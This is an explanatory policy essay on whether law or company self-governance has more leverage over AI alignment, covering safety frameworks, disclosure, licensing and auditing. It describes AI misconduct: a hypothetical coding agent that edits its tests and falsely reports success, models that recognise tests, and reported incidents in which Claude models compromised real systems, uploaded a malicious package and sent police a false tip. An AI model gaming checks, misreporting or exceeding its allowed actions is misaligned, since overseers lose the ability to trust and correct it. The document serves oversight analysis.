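# Legislation and industry self-governance: which has more leverage over AI alignment?

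## How could a law or a company policy change whether an AI system is aligned?

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. An aligned system can still be bad at its job. A bookkeeping assistant is misaligned if it invents an entry to make two accounts match and then reports success, but it is only weak if it admits that it cannot reconcile them. Behavior when nobody is checking matters because a system that behaves well only under observation will pass its tests and go wrong afterwards.

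A small number of companies make the choices that determine whether a leading AI system is aligned. These companies, called frontier developers, train models at or near the highest level of capability. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The category has no precise boundary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no threshold of size or computing power. That definition stays current as the technology changes, but a company could not use it to check whether a statute applies to its next model.

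Legislation is law that a legislature passes and that public authorities or courts enforce. Self-governance means rules that AI companies set for themselves, alone or together, with no legal duty to adopt them. It usually takes the form of a frontier safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities a company tests for and which safeguards each result triggers. The leverage of either kind of rule is how much it changes the decisions that determine a model's alignment, given what its enforcer can see, order and punish. An internal memo that the head of training follows can have more leverage than a statute with enormous fines, if companies can satisfy the statute with paperwork and train their models as before.

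### The decisions that shape a model

Bengio and colleagues describe AI development as a series of overlapping stages, and at each stage someone makes a choice that affects alignment. No single moment therefore makes a model aligned or misaligned.

The developer's choices begin with data. Staff collect and filter an immense number of examples, and they can remove harmful content or dangerous knowledge before the model learns from it. Pre-training on those examples takes weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the base model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs the developer wants and penalises those it does not. The reward sometimes comes from human preferences. For mathematics and computer code, it often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The choice of reward is probably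 the most delicate one in the process, because training strengthens whatever earns the reward, including any shortcut that satisfies the check.

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave, including what it should refuse, whose instructions take priority in a conflict, and when it should stop and ask. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Such a document affects the model only once trainers turn it into examples and rewards, but outsiders can also compare the finished model's behavior with it.

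Testing involves an alignment decision too, since someone has to choose which result is good enough. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets the specification. The tests have become less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations.

Developers use many models inside the company before the public hears of them. This use, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run these models with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let them write experimental code or launch training runs. A misaligned model in that position could damage both its own output and the successor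 it may be helping to build.

When releasing a model, the developer also decides who gets access, which tools the model can use, and what filters surround it. The developer then monitors the model's behavior and updates it. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, gives up most of its ability to correct copies later. Release is also the easiest of these decisions for outsiders to notice, while the design of a reward may be a file on an internal server.

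### What a rule needs in order to change a decision

A rule can change one of these decisions against the wishes of the people making it only if someone outside the decision can see it, order a change, and punish refusal, and knows which change would make the model more aligned. That person or group can be inside the same company. For example, a board committee is outside the decision when a product team chooses a launch date.

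The conditions roughly multiply, so when one is missing, the others achieve little. A regulator with inspectors and heavy fines achieves little if it doesn't know what to demand, as does a brilliant safety researcher if nobody has to follow their advice. Liability is a partial exception, because a court can award damages after an accident without having seen the training or knowing how to repair the model. The company then has to work out the repair itself to avoid further lawsuits. But the threat of a lawsuit motivates the company only if it expects the harm to be discovered.

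Governments have difficulty monitoring AI systems because developers hold most of the evidence. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and describe a circular problem in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel." *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that under the companies' voluntary commitments, no institution can compel a developer to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment. A legislature can create that power by statute, so its absence is due more to political choice than to technology.

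Self-governance looks weakest when it comes to punishment. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes self-governance as enforced through reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) states that an agreement among the frontier laboratories does not bind them, and looks instead to actors that can withhold money, such as government purchasers, pension funds and the largest asset managers.

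Companies are better placed than regulators to know what to change. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the more prescriptive a rule is, the more detailed the regulator's knowledge of the industry must be, and that this knowledge is scattered across the industry and may be latent, meaning that nobody has spelled it out. Companies can offer their expertise, but their advice also reflects their interests. With alignment, even a developer's own engineers may not know which change will work, though they have a better chance than an official of finding it.

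### One cheating agent, four sets of rules

In a hypothetical case, a developer finds three weeks before release that its coding agent cheats. The agent is supposed to repair a program until it passes a set of automatic tests, but in 4 out of 100 runs it edits the tests instead and tells the user that the repair worked. The staff suspect the cause is the training reward, which depended only on whether the tests passed, not how.

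They have three options:

- Block the agent from changing test files. This takes a day and stops this particular trick.
- Penalise the agent in training whenever a detector catches it cheating. This takes a week, and it might teach the agent to be honest or might teach it to cheat in ways the detector misses.
- Rebuild the training tasks so that cheating no longer pays, then retrain. This takes two months, during which a rival will release its own agent, and nobody at the company is certain that it will work.

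**With no rule**, the head of product decides. The company has a commercial reason to fix the problem, since customers do not want fake repairs, and ordinary law still applies if someone gets hurt. That legal threat is real enough that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims," as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But customers who do not notice the edited test will not complain. The one-day block is the most likely outcome because it removes the embarrassing symptom and saves the launch date, but it does not change the agent's tendency to take shortcuts when it finds them.

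Suppose a **company policy**, the developer's safety framework, says that no agent may ship if it tampers with checks in more than 1 percent of runs, unless a safety committee approves. The committee is better informed than any regulator, because the company's own staff produced the figure and the committee understands the options about as well as anyone. It can also order the two-month retraining. But the chief executive can overrule the committee, or raise the limit to 5 percent the night before launch, and no outsider can impose a penalty. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* gives a reason to expect policies to erode in this way, which is that rivals can undercut a company by spending less on safety. The policy still has some effect, because the executive must now override a written rule, but how much that helps depends on the executive. Duball cites a New York Times report that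 OpenAI ignored concerns its staff raised about the cybersecurity of its models months before the company's AI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

**A disclosure law**, or transparency mandate, makes developers disclose information without prescribing how they build models. Under a strong version, the developer must publish its framework, announce any change to it and report the cheating rate. Officials can fine it for a false report, but they cannot stop it from releasing the agent if it accurately reports a rate of 4 percent. The law's leverage comes from customers who ask questions, journalists who write stories and rivals who quote the number in sales pitches. Actual laws may give these readers less information. California's SB 53, as Kwon and Casper read it, requires summaries of risk from internal use, but not the underlying test data, and has no independent check.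 Disclosure can also backfire slightly, because a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less hard.

**A law could let officials order corrections.** They would test the agent before release, and could forbid the launch until the developer corrects the fault and punish developers who disobey. They would still have to decide what to order. If they order the developer to stop the agent editing test files, the developer can comply by installing the one-day block. If they set a ceiling of 1 percent on the official test, the developer can train against that test, and an agent that recognises the test may behave there and cheat elsewhere. An order to retrain with a different reward addresses the suspected cause, but it puts an official in charge of a design choice that the company's own engineers are unsure about.

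The power may still be worth having. The launch date was the main argument for the quick fix, and an official can remove that argument by ordering a delay, without knowing anything about reward design. The official can also require evidence that the cheating has stopped, which leaves the choice of remedy to the developer, who is best placed to make it.

All four versions assume that the developer's own tests caught the cheating. If those tests had missed it, the safety committee would have had nothing to discuss, and the developer would have had nothing to report under the disclosure law. Only officials who ran their own tests could have found it before release.

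### From the 2023 commitments to the dispute in Congress

Self-governance came before legislation. In July 2023 leading developers made voluntary commitments that they intended to keep until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Companies then wrote their own frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Statutes began to arrive the same year. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025. Governments' ability to check developers has lagged. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using information up to the end of August 2026 and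 found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

The US Congress had passed no comparable law by September 2026, when warnings from the industry forced the subject onto its agenda. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, had already urged colleagues to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium." Two days later, on 15 September, three lawmakers gave different answers, which Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported. Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," and argued that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Senator Thom Tillis, also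 a Republican, wanted the industry to work out its own rules and a way to impose consequences on companies that broke them, after which Congress could codify some of the rules. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called for strong federal standards with independent testing.

Johnson would leave companies to examine their models' behaviour, order changes and punish violations. His argument is against halting development, and it is much weaker against a law that requires tests while development continues. Tillis would draw on the industry's knowledge and add the penalties that self-governance lacks. The risk of starting with the industry is that companies propose rules they already meet. Cantwell's independent testing would let someone examine a model's behaviour without relying on the developer's account. Her federal standards would give orders a legal basis,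 but someone would still need to know what the standards should require.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that falls between the positions of Johnson and Tillis. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that it commits the companies to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the results, and that it says codifying these steps "may make sense" over time. The controls are to monitor models' "capabilities and alignment," in the wording Duball quotes. Trump called the accord "morally binding." Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short, according to Gold and Talcott (2026) in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, but the White House announced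 no enforcement mechanism.

The auditor is the part of the accord most likely to matter. *Beyond Training* compares four governance scenarios and rates pure self-regulation the weakest. It finds that only self-regulation blocks any mechanism outright, because some mechanisms need a trusted third party to verify companies' claims. It adds that self-regulation could score better if the industry set up independent auditors. Whether it did would depend on who chose the auditors and what the companies let them examine.

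The Senate had a stricter option before it the same day, a Democratic bill for enforceable technical standards. Senator Brian Schatz, a sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the biggest initial public offerings in history would really regulate themselves at the expense of shareholder profit. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill, saying it gave too much authority to a new safety board and the Commerce Department.

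## How much of AI development can lawmakers see?

Anyone who writes enforceable standards for AI needs to know how developers train and test their models, and most of the people who know this work for a developer. One line of doubt about legislation starts there. It can be called the visibility argument:

1. Developers decide in private whether a model will be aligned, when they choose how to train it, test it and use it.
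2. Lawmakers learn about those choices late, and mostly from the developers.
3. Rules written without that knowledge miss their target. They forbid harmless things, permit dangerous ones, or demand what nobody can do.
4. So legislation has little leverage over alignment.

In *What Lawmakers Need to Know About AI* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Ng worried that regulators would speak with some academics and business leaders and come away believing that they understood enough. He thought that at best a few people in the world had the information to answer questions about AI's effects on society, such as how AI-driven advertising was changing elections. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, describes "a dangerous dynamic" in which legislators depend on the expertise of a few self-interested companies. *Law Proofing the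 Future* argues that the more prescriptive a rule is, the more its writer needs to know.

Ng wants governments to compel large AI companies to disclose their activities, as many countries compel listed companies to disclose their finances. The Stanford brief recommends incident reports and audits. Both treat lawmakers' ignorance as something a law could fix, and neither concludes that it gives industry self-governance more leverage than legislation. That conclusion would follow only if laws could not get lawmakers the information they lack.

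### What stays inside the company

Training choices are probably the hardest part of AI development for lawmakers to see. Users of a finished model cannot look up the reward that shaped it, and a developer can resist questions by claiming trade secrecy. But Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that knowing a model's training data would help officials much, because researchers are still working out how such choices affect behavior. Meta, for example, trained a model on carefully selected scientific papers, and it still produced false science. Guha and colleagues would rather have companies disclose how a model performed when tested. Their argument seems right about data but weaker for rewards. An inspector who learned that the cheating coding agent described earlier was rewarded only for passing tests would know where to look for the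 problem.

Anyone can subscribe to a released model and try to make it misbehave, but outsiders cannot test the stronger models that leading companies keep to themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests before deployment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) described them as among the company's most powerful, and one was a research model for internal use. By September OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first and slowing the release of others, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This caution is probably sensible, but it lengthens the time during which only the company and the partners it picks can examine a model.

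By June 2026 Claude was writing 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August the company said AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. A senator who took evidence from the company in February would have had a badly outdated picture by the summer. Anthropic also chose the measure and used its own models to supply the ratings, and outsiders have no second source to compare the estimate with.

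Test results are hard for lawmakers to see partly because there are so many of them. Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic examined 141,006 evaluations in its July review. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described a wider search of 481 million transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did. Outsiders normally get a summary, whose author decides what matters. An agency that received all 481 million transcripts would still see little without software to search them and people who knew what to search for. The written reasoning in these transcripts is also becoming harder to rely on.

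The July incidents are the clearest case of a problem that outsiders could not have found alone. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it, including a security company's malware scanner. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. According to Anthropic, none of the affected organisations had noticed before the company told them (Fortune, 2026). If Anthropic had not disclosed the incidents, lawmakers would have had no complaint from a victim to investigate.

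### Four proposals for making companies show more

The usual remedies are disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ask whether the technical methods each one relies on exist, and whether any agency has the staff and powers to run it.

For a disclosure law to work, officials must know what to ask for and be able to check the answers. They can demand whatever is "material" and leave the company to collect it, but it is difficult to know what to ask for if they have never seen what the company has. Food labels illustrate the difficulty of checking. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave up random sampling of labels, and the Government Accountability Office concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 of them would depend largely on the food industry.

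Some of the information lawmakers want may not exist. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's effects, and researchers disagree about how to explain its outputs. If a law required developers to explain why a model is aligned, they could offer only a written argument, not an established explanation. The US government has trouble tracking even its own use of AI. A team of about thirty Stanford students needed more than a year to list the uses of AI across federal agencies. When an executive order later required agencies to publish their own lists, at most half of those with demonstrable uses did so.

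Registration sends the information to the government, which may or may not publish it. Officials have to decide which models must be registered, but researchers have no agreed measure of dangerous capability, and a stand-in such as computing power becomes outdated as smaller models catch up. A model below the threshold can also cross it later, when someone connects it to new tools, and a developer could avoid registering by adjusting a model so that it doesn't qualify. Registration also depends on enforcement. In one sample of clinical trials, almost 55 percent violated federal rules on reporting results, and officials were reluctant to punish violators. Guha and colleagues still see some use in a register because it gives each system a name, so officials can tell whether two incident reports concern the same model. There is also evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to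 register.

Licensing is the most demanding approach for an agency, because an official must decide whether to approve before the developer may proceed. Carmakers' crash tests work because they imitate real collisions, but a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate, and its developer may not know what customers will do with it. Developers also update models constantly, so the agency must decide which updates require a new license. The FDA has some experience with such approvals, having approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. Those are mostly narrow tools, and the agency was still exploring which later changes an initial approval could cover.

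An audit needs a standard to check a system against. New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software, then twice delayed enforcement while companies and the public asked what an audit had to contain. People can disagree even about a familiar standard. Health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about whether to cite a major violation. Auditors also need access. HireVue, which sells hiring software, publicised an audit but appears to have tightly limited its scope, and it showed the results only to people who signed a confidentiality agreement.

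Guha and colleagues were writing about AI in general, from hiring tools to chatbots, and some of their objections are about the number of models to regulate. They cite more than 120,000 on a single sharing platform, any number of which might need registering. A law limited to frontier developers would cover perhaps a dozen companies, judging by how many had published safety frameworks in 2025, and an agency with a modest staff could get to know them well. Narrowing the law does less to address the technical objections. An official with only one company to watch would still need a way to tell whether its model is aligned, and the developer may not have one to offer.

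### Developers miss things too

A report that Anthropic published on 9 October 2026 undermines the visibility argument's assumption that companies know what is happening in AI development and legislatures do not. The report described unintended actions by Claude models on real websites, including one that police in Philadelphia had received as a tip about a murder.

Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for public tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a small news site's account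 that quotes the report at length, adds that the tip ended up as spam and never reached investigators. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out filling in forms. It left this gap even though it was writing rules for its own experiment and had the best view of the system. Legislators would surely have done worse, but their limited access to the laboratory is only part of the reason rules about AI can miss their target.

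For two months nobody connected the run to the tip. Anthropic's systems had a record of the run, but a company can have a record that nobody there has read. The police had the tip but no reason to think that a machine had sent it. In July, too, Anthropic went through its old evaluations only after a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents prompted it to. A legal duty to look for such incidents every month could have prompted that search earlier, and lawmakers could impose that duty without knowing anything about how Claude works.

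This supports the case for legislation less than it may appear to. A reporting law would have produced no report of the Philadelphia tip until someone noticed it. And when a company does find something, it usually gets to interpret the finding. In a follow-up assessment of the July break-ins, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, and unlikely in ordinary use. It also reported that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers altered a transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, even though the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic published that transcript for others to study, which is to its credit, but its reassurance about ordinary use depends on a great many transcripts that it did not publish.

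### How the regulator of medicines got its information

Drug companies were once about as opaque as AI developers are now. In 1937 an American manufacturer sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent. The company had checked its flavor and appearance but not its toxicity, because no law required a safety test, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety to the FDA before selling a new drug, and authorized factory inspections.

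No toxicity data existed for Congress to request, so the statute made companies produce it, which they had previously had no need to do. Congress did not have to understand solvents, because the statute gave the job of reading the data to an agency that could hire chemists.

The FDA now collects evidence at several points, as Guha and colleagues describe. A company that wants to license a vaccine must submit its laboratory and clinical studies, with details of the product and how it is made. FDA staff review these at length. Before approving a drug, inspectors may visit the factory to check whether it is ready for commercial production and whether its methods match the application. They also audit the submitted data. After approval, reports of harm go into a public database, which the agency uses to spot dangers that the trials missed. The company still knows more about its drug than the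 FDA does, but it must show its evidence to get permission to sell.

The same agency let more than half the trials in that sample break the reporting rules and stopped sampling food labels, so a power to inspect is worth only as much as the willingness to use it. AI would also be harder to inspect than medicine in some respects:

- A model, unlike a pill, may behave better when it recognises a test, so an inspector who repeats the company's test may only repeat its mistake.
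- Review is slow. The FDA's median time for a standard drug application was 10.1 months in 2018, and AI developers now replace their leading models faster than that.
- Patients and doctors notice many side effects and can report them. The organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing, so a database of AI incidents would depend much more on developers monitoring their own systems.
- Permission to sell comes too late for the risks of internal deployment.

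The last difference is the easiest for lawmakers to address, because a statute can impose duties on internal use as well as sale. The first is the hardest to address, and it would remain even with full access.

### What the argument leaves standing

Rules written without enough information tend to miss their targets, but this does not mean legislation has little leverage, because a legislature can pass one law to get information and another to act on it. The first law offers a way out of the circle Kwon and Casper describe, in which oversight needs information that only oversight can compel. A legislature can give inspectors the right to enter, read and ask questions without knowing what they will find. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body, has already made a finding of this kind. It separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test,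 as Axios noted.

Guha and colleagues recommend starting with reports of adverse events, because such reports need little technical capacity in government and reveal risks that nobody thought to ask about. Agencies for aviation, workplace safety and cybersecurity already run similar systems. To check companies' claims, they favor outside auditors, overseen by a body like the one that has inspected US accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Research suggests that those inspections improved the quality of company audits, although the inspectors expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits they examined for 2022.

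The argument is a reason against laws that prescribe training methods now, since a wrong guess would bind every company at once. It is also a reason to distrust legislation that relies on what the industry says about itself. Ng warned that without more transparency, lawmakers would struggle to stop lobbyists from shaping the rules to hurt competitors.

Delay is the more serious problem. In its first year or two, a law that only gathers information changes few training decisions, except those a company would be embarrassed for an inspector to read about. The agency has to recruit people who can interpret the information, and few AI specialists work for governments. Then the legislature has to pass a second law. In the six months to August 2026, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading about a quarter of it, so the second law could easily address a way of building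 AI that no longer exists. Inspectors with standing powers would cope better than a legislature that has to pass a new law each time.

If outsiders see too little of AI development to write good rules for it, they also can't tell whether a developer is following its own rules, so secrecy is not an argument for leaving alignment to the companies.

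## Do AI companies keep the safety promises they make without a law?

Frontier developers have made public safety promises since 2023, some with dates or thresholds that outsiders could check. By 2026 a few had also become hard to keep, and whether a company keeps those promises is a better test than whether it published a suitable document.

### What the companies promised

Most frontier safety frameworks consist of if-then rules, under which a company applies protections it chose in advance if a model's dangerous capabilities exceed some threshold. For example, if a model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company must secure the model's weights against theft and block related requests before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares such preparation to fire-resistant building codes,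 which stop fires from starting, whereas fire escapes only limit the losses. Writing the rules early also means the company chooses its protections before it has a finished model and a launch date to meet.

Companies' voluntary safety rules have had some effect. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

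But most of the thresholds measure a model's capabilities, while alignment is about how it tends to behave. The coding agent described earlier, which edits its tests in 4 runs out of 100, would probably not cross any threshold in a typical framework unless it was also very capable. A company can therefore follow its framework fully and still release a misaligned model.

The people who apply the rules work for the company. At OpenAI, a staff advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, executives decide, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. *Who Can Say No?* contrasts the usual arrangement with a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. It judges a company's internal procedure for calling a halt by whether anyone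 has ever used it or tested it in front of an independent observer.

Companies have also made joint promises. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The eight commitments include attacking their own models to find faults, protecting unreleased weights, sharing information about risks and marking AI-generated content. The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that it had promised nothing about its next model. The September text fixed this by comparing each new model with the company's own best.

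At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company set for itself.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum helps its members share information about risks and agree on good practice, but it cannot order a member to delay a model.

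### Why let companies write the rules?

AI companies can change their safety policies faster than governments can pass laws. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello. He points out that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading developers. A developer can rewrite its testing policy in days and apply it to a model still in training, but it can weaken the policy just as quickly.

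Companies can also try out rules before legislators impose them on everyone. If a threshold turns out to be meaningless, a company can replace it without waiting for a law to be amended. California, New York and the EU have since built the idea of company safety frameworks into their own rules, so legislators did not have to invent a safety policy for a technology they had little information about. Voluntary rules can also spread across borders. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues. A state-backed industry alliance organised the signing, so it may not have been voluntary in the usual sense. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results.

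These are good reasons to let companies draft rules, but they do not explain why a company would keep a rule once doing so meant losing to a competitor.

### Two labs and one launch date

Suppose two labs have each finished a model. Each can delay its release for safety checks or ship at once. If both delay, each earns 3, in whatever unit the labs care about. If both ship, each earns 2, because faulty products cost them money and trust. If only one ships, it takes the market and earns 4, and the lab that waited earns 0. Lab A's earnings are:

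| | Lab B delays | Lab B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A delays** | 3 | 0 |
| **Lab A ships** | 4 | 2 |

Lab A does better by shipping whether Lab B delays (4 instead of 3) or ships (2 instead of 0). Shipping is therefore what game theorists call a dominant strategy. Lab B faces the same payoffs, so even if neither lab is reckless, both ship and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had waited.

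If a regulator fines labs for shipping without the checks, a lab's expected earnings from shipping fall by the chance of detection times the fine. This expected penalty must be above 2 to make delay the better choice when the rival ships, but only above 1 when the rival delays. Above 2, delay is better whatever the rival does, so both labs run the checks.

With a fine of 10, the result depends on how often the regulator catches an offender:

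- If the regulator catches 5 percent of unsafe releases, the expected penalty is 0.5 and both labs still ship.
- At 15 percent it is 1.5. A lab that expects its rival to delay will also delay, because 3 is more than 2.5. A lab that expects its rival to ship will ship, because 0.5 is more than 0. Trust between the labs now decides the outcome.
- At 25 percent it is 2.5, and both labs delay whatever they expect of each other.

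How well a fine deters labs depends on the chance of detection. A regulator who catches only 5 percent of offenders needs a fine above 40, ten times the largest payoff in the game. With better detection, a smaller fine that a court might uphold would deter labs equally well. The fine must also apply to both labs. If only Lab A faces an expected penalty of 2.5, it delays and earns 0 while Lab B ships and earns 4, which is the usual objection to regulating American developers but not Chinese ones.

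The numbers are invented, and real companies can ship with partial checks or release to a few customers first. But they do face financial pressure not to delay. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate from The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic's agreements for computing power over the eleven months to August 2026 may be worth up to 517 billion dollars. When a company with commitments that large delays a model, it loses revenue it has already planned to spend.

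### Customers, staff and the next round

Reputation can partly substitute for a fine. If an unsafe release would cost a lab business worth 5 once customers found out, and they would find out half the time, the expected loss is 2.5, which is enough to make delay the better choice without any law. But customers punish only the failures they notice, and a misaligned model used only inside the company has no customers who could leave.

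Staff can see more, and they are expensive to replace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they had turned down. After a few did, he writes, those companies nearly always became much more interested in the practice. He calls this part of a "Race to the Top." Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, likes the tactic but argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they care little about, which gives rivals a false impression of what recruits want. His larger objections are that Anthropic has to stay near the frontier to influence other companies, which speeds up the whole field, and that the "top" it is racing toward is still far too low.

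Repeated dealings also help labs keep their promises. Suppose the labs release a model every year, and each delays as long as the other does. If one ships early, the other ships early every year from then on. The lab that broke the promise gains 1 this year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). If each year is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 1 when *d* is at least one half. So two labs that care at least half as much about next year as about this year can keep a promise without a regulator.

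That calculation assumes that a rival always notices cheating. If it notices only with probability *q*, the threatened loss shrinks to *q* × *d*/(1 − *d*). For labs with *d* at 0.6, *q* must then be at least two thirds to deter cheating. It may be lower than that, because labs cannot easily tell whether a competitor ran its tests properly. Deterrence also requires that the next round matter to the lab. A lab that believes its next model will give it a permanent lead has little reason to protect its reputation for the year after, and several leading developers now talk about AI that builds its own successors.

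### The promises, scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked the 2023 commitments against what the companies had published. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside testers or reports its model's limitations. A company got a point if it had published enough to show that it met an indicator by the end of 2024.

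OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average for all 16 companies was 52 percent. Wang and colleagues gave Apple, which had signed last, 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. Membership may have helped, but the members are also large or well-funded companies that build the models the commitments were written for.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17 percent, or 8 of 48 possible points across three indicators per company, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This looks alarming because a developer can't correct a stolen copy of its model.

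The average score of 52 percent may be less alarming than it looks. It means that the public could confirm about half of what the companies promised, and they probably kept some of the other promises too. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything publicly. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose it scores zero, though secrecy about security is often sensible. Some of the companies scarcely develop models and may have had few weights to guard.

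The scores can also make a company look better than it is, because it earns a point for doing something regardless of how well it does it. A year after the first signatures, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws, as promised, but excluded tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The promise was worded vaguely enough to allow this. An OpenAI whistleblower described a week of rushed testing before the launch of GPT-4o. The company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A yes-or-no indicator for internal testing would still give OpenAI the point.

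Hardly any of the 30 indicators directly concern alignment. Four cover watermarks and similar labels, and three cover helping society with its major challenges and teaching people about AI. OpenAI made the clearest promise about alignment on its own in July 2023, when it said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible never got close to that share. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

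A later scorecard, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practices from all the others would have scored 52 percent, so companies could have raised their scores considerably by adopting measures already in use elsewhere. Most had not said how much risk they would accept or which capability would make them pause development.

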